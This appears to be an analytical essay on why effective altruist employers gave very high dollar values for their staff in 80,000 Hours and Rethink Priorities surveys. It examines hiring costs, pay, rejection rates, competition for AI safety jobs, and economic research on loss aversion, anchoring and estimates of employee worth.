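In October 2018, 80,000 Hours estimated in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* that the organisations it surveyed had hired only 30 to 50 people in total over the previous year. It also accepted that they sometimes turned away applicants who looked qualified. Both points seem surprising, because an employer who would turn down $450,000 rather than lose a junior colleague should want to hire almost anyone competent who applies.

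Thirty to fifty hires was a substantial number for organisations of this size. 80,000 Hours put the number of such organisations at about 20, so each had hired roughly two people on average. Each had fewer than 30 staff, and a charity of ten that hires two people and loses nobody grows by a fifth in a year. Still, anyone who took the dollar values literally would have expected much faster hiring.

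### Before and after the hire

80,000 Hours' explanation rested mostly on the difference between valuing a hire in hindsight and valuing one in advance. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a hire who works out is worth $450,000 over three years (the 2018 junior median), and one who doesn't costs $100,000 in wasted supervision and lost morale. If half of new hires work out, the average one is worth $175,000. Subtracting $100,000 for a month of senior staff time spent on the search, a figure 80,000 Hours used as an illustration, leaves $75,000. The employer could therefore honestly value a colleague at $450,000 but expect only $75,000 from the next recruit. If only four in ten hires work out, it should expect $20,000.

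80,000 Hours also argued that a small organisation can absorb only so many newcomers at once. 80,000 Hours had itself followed advice from Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, to hire slowly. Each new person adds a working relationship with everyone already there, and any of these can go wrong. Growing a team from ten to twelve people raises the number of pairs of colleagues from 45 to 66, an increase of nearly half. An organisation that limits its growth therefore has a fixed number of places each year. It gains a lot from filling one of them with a better person, and if it has two places, it turns away the third-best applicant, however good.

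Many managers won't trust a new person with high-stakes work without months of training, so they may place a very high value on someone who can start unsupervised and almost none on someone who can't. One disgruntled employee can temporarily undo the work of several good ones, so managers are cautious even when the average hire is worth making. Some able applicants can't demonstrate their ability, and others look suitable on paper but don't share the unusual moral views that a few of these organisations hold.

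GiveWell had made the same points in 2013, before 80,000 Hours published the dollar values it was now defending. In *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, GiveWell answered people who kept asking why it didn't hire more staff when it had the money. It said that hiring uses staff time now to gain staff time later, because senior people have to train and evaluate each newcomer before anyone can rely on the work. Six to twelve months or more could pass between starting a search and the new person's first day. GiveWell had found that résumés and short interviews predicted performance extremely poorly, with some outstanding employees looking borderline and some apparent stars fitting badly. Some hires and trial hires had taken more work to supervise than they contributed, although the good ones had contributed many times the effort put into them.

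GiveWell offered little evidence for any of this, since it couldn't discuss individual staff in public. But it wrote four years before the surveys first reported retention prices, so it wasn't defending their results. It said the problem was milder for bookkeeping and simple web development, where it had found outside contractors fairly easily because it could define the work and check the results. 80,000 Hours counted web developers and administrators among the junior roles in its surveys, so slow hiring is harder to excuse for some junior posts than for research posts.

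### If hiring costs so much, why not donate?

Alex Gordon-Brown, who had worked on recruitment for an organisation outside the movement, accepted most of this account but drew the opposite conclusion. Donors don't need training or take up managers' time, and they can't demoralise the team. Gordon-Brown therefore saw each drawback of hiring that 80,000 Hours described as another reason to prefer earning to give, and to lower the dollar value of a hire that job seekers were comparing with their donations.

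The person who had written the survey question replied that donations spent on new staff carry the same costs, because someone still has to find and train those people. Gordon-Brown agreed that the costs would then cancel out. But 80,000 Hours had just explained that these organisations were growing about as fast as they could manage, so he didn't expect extra money to go on extra hiring. It could go on higher salaries, advertising or grants to other groups. He thought this was closer to how 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism had used extra funding over roughly the previous 18 months.

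He then went further, arguing that a sensible employer keeps hiring until the next hire would do no more good than whatever else the managers could do with their time. At that point one more hire is worth about nothing, even if every existing employee is worth a great deal. This argument lay behind his objection to Benjamin Todd's model of a $1 million organisation.

Todd objected that if you subtract the value of every alternative, only the best activity can come out above zero, so a result near zero is good. Gordon-Brown answered that he had subtracted only the value of senior staff's time. That time matters here because an employee takes it up, unlike a donor.

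They also disagreed about which management time to subtract. Todd thought employers had already allowed for day-to-day supervision. For example, a hire might raise $1 million but take a $100,000 salary and use management time that would otherwise have raised $800,000. Losing that person would cost the employer only $100,000, so it would be odd to ask for $1 million in compensation. Todd therefore thought a job seeker should subtract only the time spent on hiring, which gave a correction of just 14% for junior staff.

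That percentage depends almost entirely on his guess that hiring takes one month of senior staff time. Each further month takes off another 14 percentage points, so a search that took a little over seven months of that time would reduce the price to zero. GiveWell describes hiring with trials, periodic evaluations and close checking of early work, which sounds like more than one month, though some of that is supervision, which Todd thought employers had already counted.

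Todd agreed that job seekers should use a lower figure, but he thought the October post had overemphasised the cost of hiring, which he didn't believe was the main reason the figures were high. The question's author added a line to the post saying that the numbers would be inflated even for someone with a job offer. Gordon-Brown largely agreed with the others' description of how hiring works but never accepted Todd's treatment of supervision. The exchange ended with Todd apologising that they had been talking at cross purposes.

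Gordon-Brown was right that 80,000 Hours' readers were using the prices for the wrong comparison. But his zero is the value of opening one more post, and most applicants are applying for a post that is already open and that the employer will fill with somebody. The search costs about the same whoever is hired, so the successful applicant adds whatever they do better than the runner-up. Neither the retention price nor zero measures that difference, but the runner-up premium comes closer.

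### Why they didn't raise pay

Economists would ask what slow-hiring employers were offering to pay, because a shortage exists only at a given price. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a blog post that tried to check 80,000 Hours' claims against hiring records, included a friend's criticism of the draft on this point. The friend wrote that nobody says there are no onions, only that there are none at 10 rupees a kilo. If these employers were desperate for researchers, the friend asked, had they raised salaries a lot, and if they couldn't afford to, weren't they short of money after all? *Have You Tried Hiring People?* later argued that the movement, which by then had far more money, should raise salaries until enough qualified people applied.

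In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked employers what they might do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent, and whether they would raise salaries. It published sixteen anonymous replies. Five employers said existing staff would resent a better-paid newcomer unless they got a rise too. One faced institutional limits on pay. Several doubted that money would help at all, including one who wrote that qualified people "just don't really exist". Another feared that higher salaries would look bad to donors and do little to attract the best candidates, who were also the most altruistic. Others said they would raise pay, or spend the money on training programmes, recruiters or referral bounties.

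Only one respondent put numbers on a pay rise. This person guessed that 50% higher salaries would bring in about 10% more hires, and that total costs would go up by about 30%, since existing staff would need the rise too. For an organisation with a yearly budget B that makes h hires a year, each extra hire would then cost

0.3 × B ÷ (0.1 × h) = 3B ÷ h

A charity that spends $1 million a year and makes two hires would pay $1.5 million for each additional hire, or $600,000 if it made five hires a year. The median value employers put on losing a senior employee that year was $1 million, so it would be consistent for the charity making two hires to give a typical value and still refuse to raise pay.

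The same respondent thought existing staff might also become 5% to 10% more productive, which in a team of ten is worth half to one extra person. If each extra hire stays for three years, the charity's additional $300,000 a year buys between 1.1 and 1.6 years of work, at roughly $190,000 to $270,000 each. The 2017 medians come to about $83,000 a year for junior staff and $333,000 for senior staff. A pay rise was therefore poor value for an employer that wanted junior people, fairly good value for one that wanted senior people, and very good value for anyone who really valued a colleague at $10 million.

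All this arithmetic rests on one person's guess, but it suggests that the typical prices are consistent with leaving pay unchanged and the very high ones are not. An employer who named $10 million and didn't raise salaries must either have thought, as some respondents did, that no salary would attract the right people, or not have meant the figure quite literally.

By 2020 salaries had gone up a bit, which Todd thought sensible. In his conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he said that higher pay tends to achieve less than people expect. Those who care most about doing good tend to care least about money, and universities have fixed pay scales. He also stressed fairness between colleagues, which can make a single appointment very expensive. If a candidate will join a team of ten only for $50,000 a year more than the others earn, the extra pay costs $150,000 over three years, or $1.65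 million if all ten colleagues get the same rise.

Low pay alone is weak evidence that employers exaggerated. The 2018 junior median works out at $150,000 a year on top of salary, if respondents subtracted salary as they were meant to, while 80,000 Hours put a typical GiveWell salary at under $100,000. But an employer pays what it takes to fill a post, which can be much less than the work is worth. GiveWell said it had consistently hired people who cared about its mission for far less than they could earn in business. Salary therefore indicates the minimum value an employer places on a hire, but is little guide to the maximum. Better evidence would be how often these employers let a first-choice candidate turn them down over pay rather than offer more.

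### Open Philanthropy's 2018 round

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advertised for research analysts who could work on many subjects. It had money, and four of its staff answered that year's survey. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser 2019) describes the round, which led to five hires, as one of the organisation's top priorities for the year.

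*A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* gives figures for this round and for a much smaller one that November at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which was looking for one researcher and one operations person:

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Offered a trial | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | More than 100 with very strong résumés | 59 | 17 | 5 |
| Effective Altruism Foundation | 66 in two weeks | 10 | 4 | 2 |

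Todd remembered 12 trials at Open Philanthropy. Both numbers would be right if five people turned the offer down.

Muehlhauser thought that perhaps the biggest lesson was that "the pool of available and interested talent is quite strong". Many readers concluded that Open Philanthropy no longer had trouble finding people, but Todd disagreed in the conversation with Koehler and colleagues. He argued that a foundation with billions of dollars could easily have paid a sixth analyst, so it must have been short of something other than applicants with strong résumés. He thought it lacked people who could do the research well from the start, and perhaps also managers to train the rest. Koehler added that the twelve probably differed a lot, since only five were hired.

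That inference is weaker than it looks, because the blogger says Open Philanthropy had set out to hire five people. If it had only five places from the beginning, it would have rejected seven of the twelve trial analysts even if all were equally good. But an employer that expected most trials to succeed would be unlikely to offer 17 to fill five posts. Most likely, Open Philanthropy had limited places and also expected many trials to fail, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours had said about slow hiring in general.

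The round also allows a rough estimate of what hiring costs. Its twelve three-month trials add up to three years of work by people still being assessed. Suppose each trial took a tenth of a manager's time, which 80,000 Hours values, for illustration, at $100,000 a year. Supervision would then cost $300,000, or $60,000 for each of the five hires. That happens to be close to the $63,000 that Todd's 14% takes off the junior price, but it leaves out the interviews, the work tests and three months' pay for each of the seven who left.

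Muehlhauser, quoted by 80,000 Hours, also reported that in most cases Open Philanthropy couldn't judge a candidate's fit well until about two months into the trial. By then it had already used résumés, work tests and interviews to cut more than a hundred promising applicants to 17. Some of those it rejected early would probably have done as well as the people it hired. This supports the concern raised about the 2024 premiums, that employers can't reliably tell their top two candidates apart in a hiring round, but it doesn't mean Open Philanthropy's staff were worth less than it believed.

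The smaller round, described in *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, gives very weak support to GiveWell's complaint that research ability is hard to spot in advance. The foundation compared scores on a test of general mental ability with its other assessments, including work tests and interviews. The correlation was 0.79 for operations candidates and only 0.19 for research candidates. With four people in one group and six in the other, these numbers could easily be due to chance.

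Peter Hurford told the blogger's readers that Rethink Charity and Charity Science, which had both taken part in the surveys, had no problem finding junior staff and were turning down senior applicants they would have loved to hire. The blogger concluded that several organisations weren't short of talent. The friend who criticised the draft pointed out that rejection rates and survey answers test different claims. A high rejection rate shows that many people want the job, but not how much the employer would lose if the person who got it left.

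### What rejection costs

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* includes a rejected applicant's log of applications, with the stage reached and the hours spent on each. Ten of the applications took 88 hours in total. Two were for project manager jobs at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the applicant reached the final interview both times but got no offer. Another employer interviewed the applicant and then decided not to hire anyone. According to the blogger, the post received more votes than any other on the Effective Altruism Forum up to then.

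One commenter on *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* thought the talk of shortages had failed to distinguish between senior and junior jobs. In the commenter's view, employers would hire nearly everyone who met a very high bar for some senior roles, such as leading a research group. Junior roles had far more good applicants than places, and no manager could train dozens of people at once. A 23-year-old consultant who heard only that the movement needed talent might give up a promising career and spend years applying without success. The commenter wanted employers to publish the number of applicants per place.

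80,000 Hours advised people to try for these jobs without giving up much, and to keep a solid back-up plan. It put the chance of success for any one application at under 10%, sometimes well under, with only 20 to 40 openings a year. It still wanted more people to apply, because some of those who got jobs had almost not applied. Another commenter asked how much better the best candidate would be if twice as many people applied, and whether that would make up for the lost time and goodwill of everyone who was rejected.

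Todd found the balance hard to judge, but the 2024 figures allow a rough estimate. If ability follows a bell curve and employers can see it, doubling a pool of 66 applicants improves the best applicant by about two thirds of the usual gap between the best and second best. For a junior post, where the median runner-up premium is $50,000, the larger pool is worth about $33,000 to the employer. If the 66 extra applicants each spend nine hours applying, their time is worth about $30,000 in total at $50 an hour. For a senior post, where the median premium is $225,000, the employer gains about $150,000, so the wider search looks clearly worthwhile.

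Nine hours is too high for a typical applicant, since most drop out at the first stage, but it leaves out discouragement, which the commenter worried about more. Employers also can't judge ability accurately, which lowers the gain from a larger pool. The employer gets that gain while applicants bear most of the burden, so an employer has little reason to stop widening the pool when it should.

### AI safety rounds in 2025 and 2026

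Competition for jobs has since become much fiercer, at least in AI safety. *Hiring Associate*, a job advert from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the task of picking the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications. That is one in 500, compared with one in 33 in the Effective Altruism Foundation's round. Spending one minute on each application would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

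According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research training fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish one in 2026. Yet the hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot Impact were short of people who could work independently.

The scarcity of supervisors helps explain how both can be true. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors for each cohort, including the one in summer 2026. If 2,000 graduates needed the same ratio in their first jobs, the field would have to find nearly 1,700 mentors. (Mentors work part-time and graduates need less help than fellows, so the real number would be much lower.)

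Higher salaries might attract a few supervisors from other fields, but a charity that raises pay for everyone faces the same cost problem as in 2017. Without valuations from AI safety employers themselves, the closest figure to compare with their pay is the 2024 median premium for hiring the first choice over the runner-up in a junior post, which was $50,000. If that covers three years, it would justify paying the first choice at most about $17,000 a year more than the runner-up, and less if colleagues asked for the same raise.

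A pool of thousands may make this premium smaller or larger, depending on how ability is distributed. If ability follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the best two applicants shrinks as the pool grows, from about 0.36 standard deviations among 100 people to about 0.25 among 15,000. If a few people are many times as productive as the rest, as Todd suspects of researchers, the gap can widen. Under a power law, for example, the ratio of the best applicant's output to the second's is typically the same in a pool of any size, but both produce more in a larger pool, so the difference in output grows. GovAI's 15,000 applications don't show which distribution is right. An employer could learn more by also hiring a few of its second choices and comparing their performance with that of its first choices.

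## What other research says about such estimates

For more than fifty years, economists have asked people to price things they rarely buy or sell, such as hunting permits and clean air. Personnel psychologists have asked supervisors to estimate their workers' worth in dollars for almost as long. Neither group seems to have studied charities like those in these surveys, but both have questioned far more people and have sometimes checked the answers against real payments or output records.

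### The price of giving something up

In the best-known experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to some subjects and asked the least they would accept to give them up. They asked other subjects how much they would pay for a mug. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) gives the median answers as $7.12 for owners and $2.87 for buyers, so owners valued the mugs about two and a half times as highly. Employers in the 2017 and 2018 surveys were in the owners' position, because they already had the colleague and were naming a price for losing them.

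Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. Across 201 experiments, willingness to accept was on average 7.17 times willingness to pay, and the median ratio was 2.60. They excluded a ratio of 2,858 from a study of salmonella. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found an overall ratio of 3.28, according to Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues (2020) in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services*. Rotteveel and colleagues pooled individual answers from six healthcare studies and found a smaller ratio of 1.86. Wang, Yan and Li (2025) reviewed more recent healthcare research and describe the gap as persistent.

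Dividing the 2018 medians by these ratios gives a rough idea of what the same employers might have offered to pay to keep someone for three years:

| Ratio | Where it comes from | Senior hire ($3.0 million) | Junior hire ($450,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.86 | Rotteveel and colleagues, healthcare | $1.61 million | $242,000 |
| 2.60 | Horowitz and McConnell, median | $1.15 million | $173,000 |
| 3.28 | Tunçel and Hammitt, overall | $915,000 | $137,000 |
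| 7.17 | Horowitz and McConnell, mean | $418,000 | $63,000 |

It is hard to say which row fits best. Horowitz and McConnell found that the less a good resembles something people ordinarily buy in a shop, the higher the ratio. Employers buy labour in a market, but they can't buy another copy of a particular colleague, and what a charity produces is often a public good. These differences suggest one of the lower rows. But Tunçel and Hammitt found a smaller gap among people with experience of valuing the good in real markets, and managers have some practice deciding what to pay staff.

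The lower figures are not the true values either. Suppose a colleague is worth V to an employer who weighs every loss λ times as heavily as an equal gain. When the employer gives up the colleague, the colleague is the loss. When the employer pays to keep the colleague, the money is the loss. In the simplest version of Charles-Cadogan's equations, this gives

willingness to accept = λ × V

willingness to pay = V ÷ λ

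The price for losing someone divided by the price for keeping them is λ², so a ratio of 3.28 means that λ is about 1.8. The first price is then 1.8 times too high and the second 1.8 times too low. On this reading, the 2018 medians fall to about $1.66 million for a senior hire and $248,000 for a junior one, or $83,000 a year for the junior hire. That is less than the $125,000 a year donated by Jeff, the Google engineer, so he should keep donating, whereas the uncorrected median implied that he should have taken a junior job.

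Loss aversion may not be the right explanation. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues asked 4,000 American adults how they valued lotteries, with real rewards depending on their answers. They found the usual gap between selling and buying prices, but little evidence that it was related to loss aversion. The two prices were also weakly correlated at best, so someone who demanded a lot to sell a lottery ticket would not necessarily pay much for one. An average ratio might therefore correct a group's average answer, but not an individual employer's. An employer who wanted $10 million for losing a colleague might have paid no more to keep one than an employer who wanted $1 million.

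Part of the gap may not be an error. A charity that spends $1 million a year can't pay $3 million to keep its research director, but it can ask for $3 million in compensation for losing the director. Standard economic theory also allows a large gap when money can't buy a substitute for what someone has lost. Some of the employers who thought that no salary would attract the right people may have been describing this situation.

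In the most relevant experiment, Shetzer and Bobko (1987) compared estimates of employees' worth when the question was about losing employees and when it was about gaining them. The estimates were significantly higher when the question was about a loss, according to *Decision making factors in estimating SDy in utility analysis*, a thesis on how people make such judgements.

The 2018 survey described the loss of an employee more plainly than the 2017 survey did, while the 2024 respondents imagined a hiring round, before they had anyone to lose. Rethink Priorities listed the loss of an existing employee first among the differences between the earlier questions and its own. Shetzer and Bobko's result suggests that this difference alone could have made the 2024 prices lower than the earlier ones.

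### No real money

Respondents to these surveys had no money at stake in their answers. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay, and economists have usually studied it in buyers. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, compared hypothetical and real payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was only 1.35, although a few extreme results raised the mean to 2.60.

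*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) reported an average bias of 21% for consumer goods, with larger biases for expensive and specialist products. Some studies find no bias. *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ* (Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler, 2025) tested over 2,100 German and French investors and found that they were not willing to pay significantly more when the choices were hypothetical.

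Employers in these surveys named a price they would accept, and many researchers had expected the bias to be worse for such prices. But *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) examined 86 results from 21 studies and found that most showed either no bias or less than is usual for willingness to pay. The belief in an extreme bias seemed to come from one study. Penn and Hu also asked people how much they would take for a container of honey, with real money for some and imaginary money for others, and found no significant difference. Horowitz and McConnell had similarly found that the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay was about as large with real money as without it.

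So there is no good case for dividing the employers' prices by one number because they were pricing a loss and then by another because the money was imaginary. But these studies dealt with very small sums. The largest hypothetical value in the data of Murphy and colleagues was $301. They found that the bias grew with the amount: almost nothing at $10, but a factor of two at $32.50. Their simplest equation was

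ln(real payment) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(hypothetical payment) + 0.046 × [ln(hypothetical payment)]²

For a hypothetical payment of $26.55, the average in the data, the equation gives a real payment of $10.24. For the 2018 survey median of $3 million, it gives about $57 million, which would mean that people pay nineteen times what they say they would. The equation fits small purchases but is useless for sums this large.

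Charles-Cadogan argues that losses should be weighted more like gains when a transaction is large, familiar or similar to an ordinary market trade. If this is right, the divisions in the table correct too much. However, the argument is theoretical, and no one has tested it on employers.

Murphy and colleagues also found less bias when people chose between stated options than when they had to name a price. A survey organiser could therefore ask some employers whether they would accept $300,000 for losing a colleague, and others whether they would accept $1 million or $3 million. About 20 answers would give only a rough estimate of the typical price, but employers wouldn't have to come up with a figure in two minutes.

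### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just considered, an effect known as anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds that people who first see a high number give answers about 0.8 standard deviations higher than those who first see a low one. The effect remains large after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. It is weaker, or disappears, when the first number is random or measures something different, or when people have an incentive to be accurate.

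None of those conditions held in 2018. The 2017 results were dollar prices for the same kind of hire and came from respected colleagues, and nobody earned anything for being accurate.

The spread of the 2018 answers indicates how much anchoring could matter. The 90th-percentile price for a senior hire was 53 times the 10th-percentile price. If the answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a shift of 0.8 standard deviations would multiply an answer by about 3.6. The senior median tripled between 2017 and 2018, so anchoring could in principle account for all of the rise. Respondents in 2018 could have read about a mean of $7.6 million, whereas 2017 respondents who remembered the 2016 results would have had a few hundred thousand dollars in mind.

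But the real effect was probably smaller. Some respondents won't have read the earlier results, and others may have remembered the 2017 median of $1 million or their own previous answer. Nobody compared respondents who knew the old figures with those who didn't. Moving towards a colleague's estimate can also be sensible, since the colleague may know more.

Anchoring may also have happened within the 2024 survey, where each person gave six prices in one sitting. The typical vacancy price was four or five times the runner-up premium, and the typical recruit price was about five times the vacancy price. For every question, the median for senior staff was four to five times that for junior staff. These ratios may reflect how employers really see their staff, but they would also appear if people settled on one number and multiplied it by roughly five whenever the next question seemed to be about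 something bigger. Rethink Priorities could test this by varying the order of the questions.

### Supervisors' estimates in ordinary jobs

Personnel psychologists started estimating the dollar value of workers to work out whether a better hiring test is worth its cost. That depends on how much more money an employer makes by hiring a better worker. They usually measure this as the dollar value of one standard deviation of job performance, which they call SDy.

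In 1979 Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and two colleagues proposed a simple way to estimate SDy, the standard deviation of workers' yearly output in dollars. A supervisor estimates the yearly dollar value of the output of an average worker, of one who does better than 85% of the others, and of one who does better than only 15%. On a bell curve, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the average. If a supervisor values the average worker's output at $120,000 and the 85th-percentile worker's at $160,000, SDy is about $40,000. The gap between the average worker and the 15th-percentile worker gives a second estimate.

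This research led to the rule of thumb that SDy is at least 40% of salary, as stated in Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998). Direct calculations from the accounts of a group of retail outlets gave 74% to 100% of salary. Schmidt and Hunter also pointed out that applicants vary more than existing staff, and that the variation among applicants is what matters in hiring.

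*Estimates of the Dollar Value of Employee Output in Utility Analyses* (1992) compares the spread in supervisors' estimates, as a percentage of the average worker's value, with the spread in what employees actually produced, and finds the two quite similar. The supervisors were less accurate at converting output into money. Their dollar values for the average worker were too low, which doesn't suggest that bosses generally exaggerate what their staff are worth.

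If leaders of effective altruist organisations are like these supervisors, their relative judgements may be more reliable than their dollar estimates. The claim that a typical junior runner-up would add 80% as much value as the first choice would then be more reliable than either of the two dollar estimates it is based on. But the two groups may differ, because a research charity has few people in the same job and doesn't sell its reports, so its director has much less evidence of a hire's value than a sales manager does.

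Other studies were less encouraging about the method. Myors, Carstairs and Todorov (2002) prepared people to work out percentiles and gave them all the information they needed, but their estimates were still "grossly in error". Johnston, in a thesis comparing several ways of estimating SDy, found that the 40% rule gave higher figures than the supervisors' estimates, so 40% may not always be a minimum. The thesis also found that performance did not follow a bell curve.

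How much output varies between workers also depends on the job. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) found considerably more variation in sales jobs than in other jobs. Charity fundraising may resemble sales more than administration does.

### A benchmark for the runner-up premium

This research makes it possible to estimate what the first choice should be worth compared with the second in an ordinary job:

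premium per year = gap between the top two × accuracy of selection × SDy

Among 100 applicants whose ability follows a bell curve, the best two differ by about 0.36 standard deviations on average. In a job that pays $100,000 a year, a standard deviation is worth $40,000 under the 40% rule. An employer that could rank applicants perfectly would gain about $14,400 a year by getting its first choice instead of its second.

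Real employers can't rank applicants perfectly. A selection method's accuracy is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for a useless one. Schmidt and Hunter put the best combinations of methods, such as a test of general mental ability together with a sample of the work, at about 0.63 to 0.65. At 0.63, the premium falls to about $9,100 a year.

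| Value of one standard deviation | Per year, perfect selection | Per year, accuracy of 0.63 | Over three years, accuracy of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (40% of salary) | $14,400 | $9,100 | $27,000 |
| $74,000 (74%) | $26,600 | $16,800 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 (100%) | $36,000 | $22,700 | $68,000 |

The mean junior premium in the 2024 survey was $88,737, nearly ten times the yearly benchmark under the 40% rule but only a little over three times the three-year benchmark. The median of $50,000 matches the middle row exactly if employers were thinking of a three-year job. Rethink Priorities did not specify a period, so employers may have had a different one in mind, but the typical junior answer is at least in the range that research on ordinary jobs would suggest.

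The senior premiums are harder to reconcile with the 40% rule. For a senior post that pays $150,000, the rule gives about $41,000 over three years. The median answer was $225,000, five and a half times as much, and the mean was $455,278. Valuing a standard deviation at a full year's salary raises the benchmark to about $102,000, still less than half the median.

The benchmark can't test the retention or vacancy prices in the same way, because SDy measures how much workers differ from each other, not how much an average worker is worth compared with an unfilled position.

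#### When each employee has a large effect

Salary is a poor guide to the value of someone's work when a small staff directs a lot of other people's money. For an employer with a selection accuracy of 0.63, a standard deviation in job performance would have to be worth about $130,000 a year to justify the mean junior premium over three years, and about $669,000 a year to justify the mean senior premium.

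The GiveWell example from 80,000 Hours, in which each employee moved about $4 million a year on average, shows how this is possible. An employee one standard deviation above average would be worth an extra $130,000 a year if they made GiveWell's whole $100 million do 0.13% more good. The senior figure would require a 0.67% improvement. Neither seems far-fetched for people who decide which charities to recommend, although nobody has measured how much one analyst changes GiveWell's recommendations.

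The example doesn't apply to an organisation that spends $1 million a year and doesn't direct anyone else's money. For that organisation, $130,000 is 13% of its budget, and $669,000 is about two thirds.

#### When output is skewed

The benchmark would also be higher if a few people produced far more than the rest. 80,000 Hours noted that some people who have studied productivity think researchers' output varies a hundredfold. It also suggested that gaps between candidates might be unusually large at effective altruist organisations, because many of their jobs require knowledge that few people have, and employers may already have hired most of those people.

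Suppose output follows a power law in which only an eighth as many people reach twice any given level of output, and the average applicant would produce $100,000 worth of work a year. The best of 100 applicants would then produce, on average, about $140,000 a year more than the second best, ten times the bell-curve figure. The typical gap would be about half as large, because a few extraordinary people raise the average. The second-best applicant would typically produce 79% as much as the best, close to the 80% implied by employers' junior prices in 2024.

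That match may be a coincidence, because employers might already have subtracted pay and management time. The calculation also assumes that an employer can spot the best person in advance. Some of the hundredfold variation in researchers' output comes from luck and from abilities that nobody can see in an interview, so the runner-up premium should include only the part an employer can predict.

### Mistakes in both directions

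In its 2019 notes, 80,000 Hours listed several reasons employers might have misjudged the value of their staff, including self-promotion. Leaders might be overconfident about the people they had chosen, or might want their own work to look valuable. But when 80,000 Hours asked about hypothetical recruits in 2018, most of the people who put a value on a technical AI safety researcher worked at organizations that wouldn't have hired one, and their median estimate was still $2.5 million. Pride in their own hires can't explain that estimate, although pride in the movement might.

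Respondents may also have failed to imagine how their organisation would adjust to losing someone, because a colleague's absence is easier to picture than everything the team would do about it. 80,000 Hours compared this to the way people overestimate how unhappy a bad event will make them. Suppose an employee adds $200,000 a year, and six months after they leave, the rest of the team has taken over the more important half of their work without dropping anything valuable. The loss over three years is $350,000, but a respondent who didn't consider the adjustment would say $600,000. That respondent may also struggle to think quickly of good uses for a large donation, which would make the money seem less valuable and raise their estimate further.

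Other mistakes would make the estimates too low. A new hire can help an organisation grow and may later manage others, making further hiring possible. If a junior employee can supervise two more people by the third year, and each adds $50,000 a year, an estimate that ignores them leaves out $100,000 in that year alone. Hires may also take what they have learned to other organisations. 80,000 Hours thought that much of the value of junior staff might come from growth and later jobs, which respondents can easily forget when they answer in a couple of minutes.

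80,000 Hours advised readers who had less trust in the estimates to rely more on their prior beliefs. The research on ordinary jobs offers a starting point for those beliefs. A reader who gave equal weight to the three-year benchmark of $27,000 and the mean junior answer of $88,737 by taking their geometric mean would get about $49,000, almost exactly the 2024 median.

### Which explanations have the most direct evidence

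Confusion and haste are the explanations with the most direct evidence, because respondents said that the questions were hard and that they felt rushed. This explains the wide spread of answers and some of the very high means. If the right answer is $1 million, and half of a group says $10 million while the other half says $100,000, the mean is about $5 million. But confusion alone doesn't explain why the typical answer was so high.

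Asking about a loss can raise the price people give. Shetzer and Bobko found this in estimates of employees' worth, which is very close to what these leaders were estimating, and many other experiments have found it with other goods. Judging by those experiments, the effect could plausibly make a price two or three times too high, but not thirty times.

The general evidence for anchoring is very strong, but the evidence that it affected these respondents is circumstantial. The 2017 prices were well known by 2018, but nobody has shown that they changed the 2018 answers. Anchoring on those prices also can't explain why the 2017 answers were high.

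There is also good evidence of real differences between workers, but it comes from ordinary jobs. These differences are large enough to explain a typical junior runner-up premium. The senior premiums would make sense only if an organisation's employees differed greatly in output or each had a lot of influence.

Social desirability, meaning the wish to give answers that make a good impression, has much less evidence behind it. David Moss of Rethink Priorities suspected it was a likelier explanation than confusion, because differently worded questions kept producing high answers. But the answers would also be high if leaders anchored on well-known figures, or if their staff really are very valuable. It is also unclear whether high answers make a better impression, since 80,000 Hours thought they were uncomfortable to give and might discourage donors. Nobody has tested whether leaders failed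 to imagine how they would adjust to losing a hire, either.

The hypothetical nature of the survey questions is the weakest explanation, because most research on willingness to accept is evidence against it. But that research used goods like honey, and no one has run a similar test by actually offering a charity $3 million to give up an employee.

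## How the supply of funding changes the answers

An employer that can raise money whenever it wants has little use for another donation, so the dollar value it gives for a hire depends more on its finances than on the person it hired. 80,000 Hours thought this might explain some of the high answers to its surveys.

### Dividing by the value of a dollar

The relationship is simple:

stated price = value of the hire ÷ value of the marginal dollar

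Suppose a think tank measures its work in policy reports, and a researcher would add four good ones over three years after all costs. If an extra $1 million would pay for eight reports, the researcher is worth $500,000. The think tank then receives a large grant and spends it on the best reports it had planned. The next million would pay for only two, so the researcher is now worth $2 million. The researcher's dollar value has quadrupled because an extra million does a quarter as much good, though the researcher's work hasn't changed.

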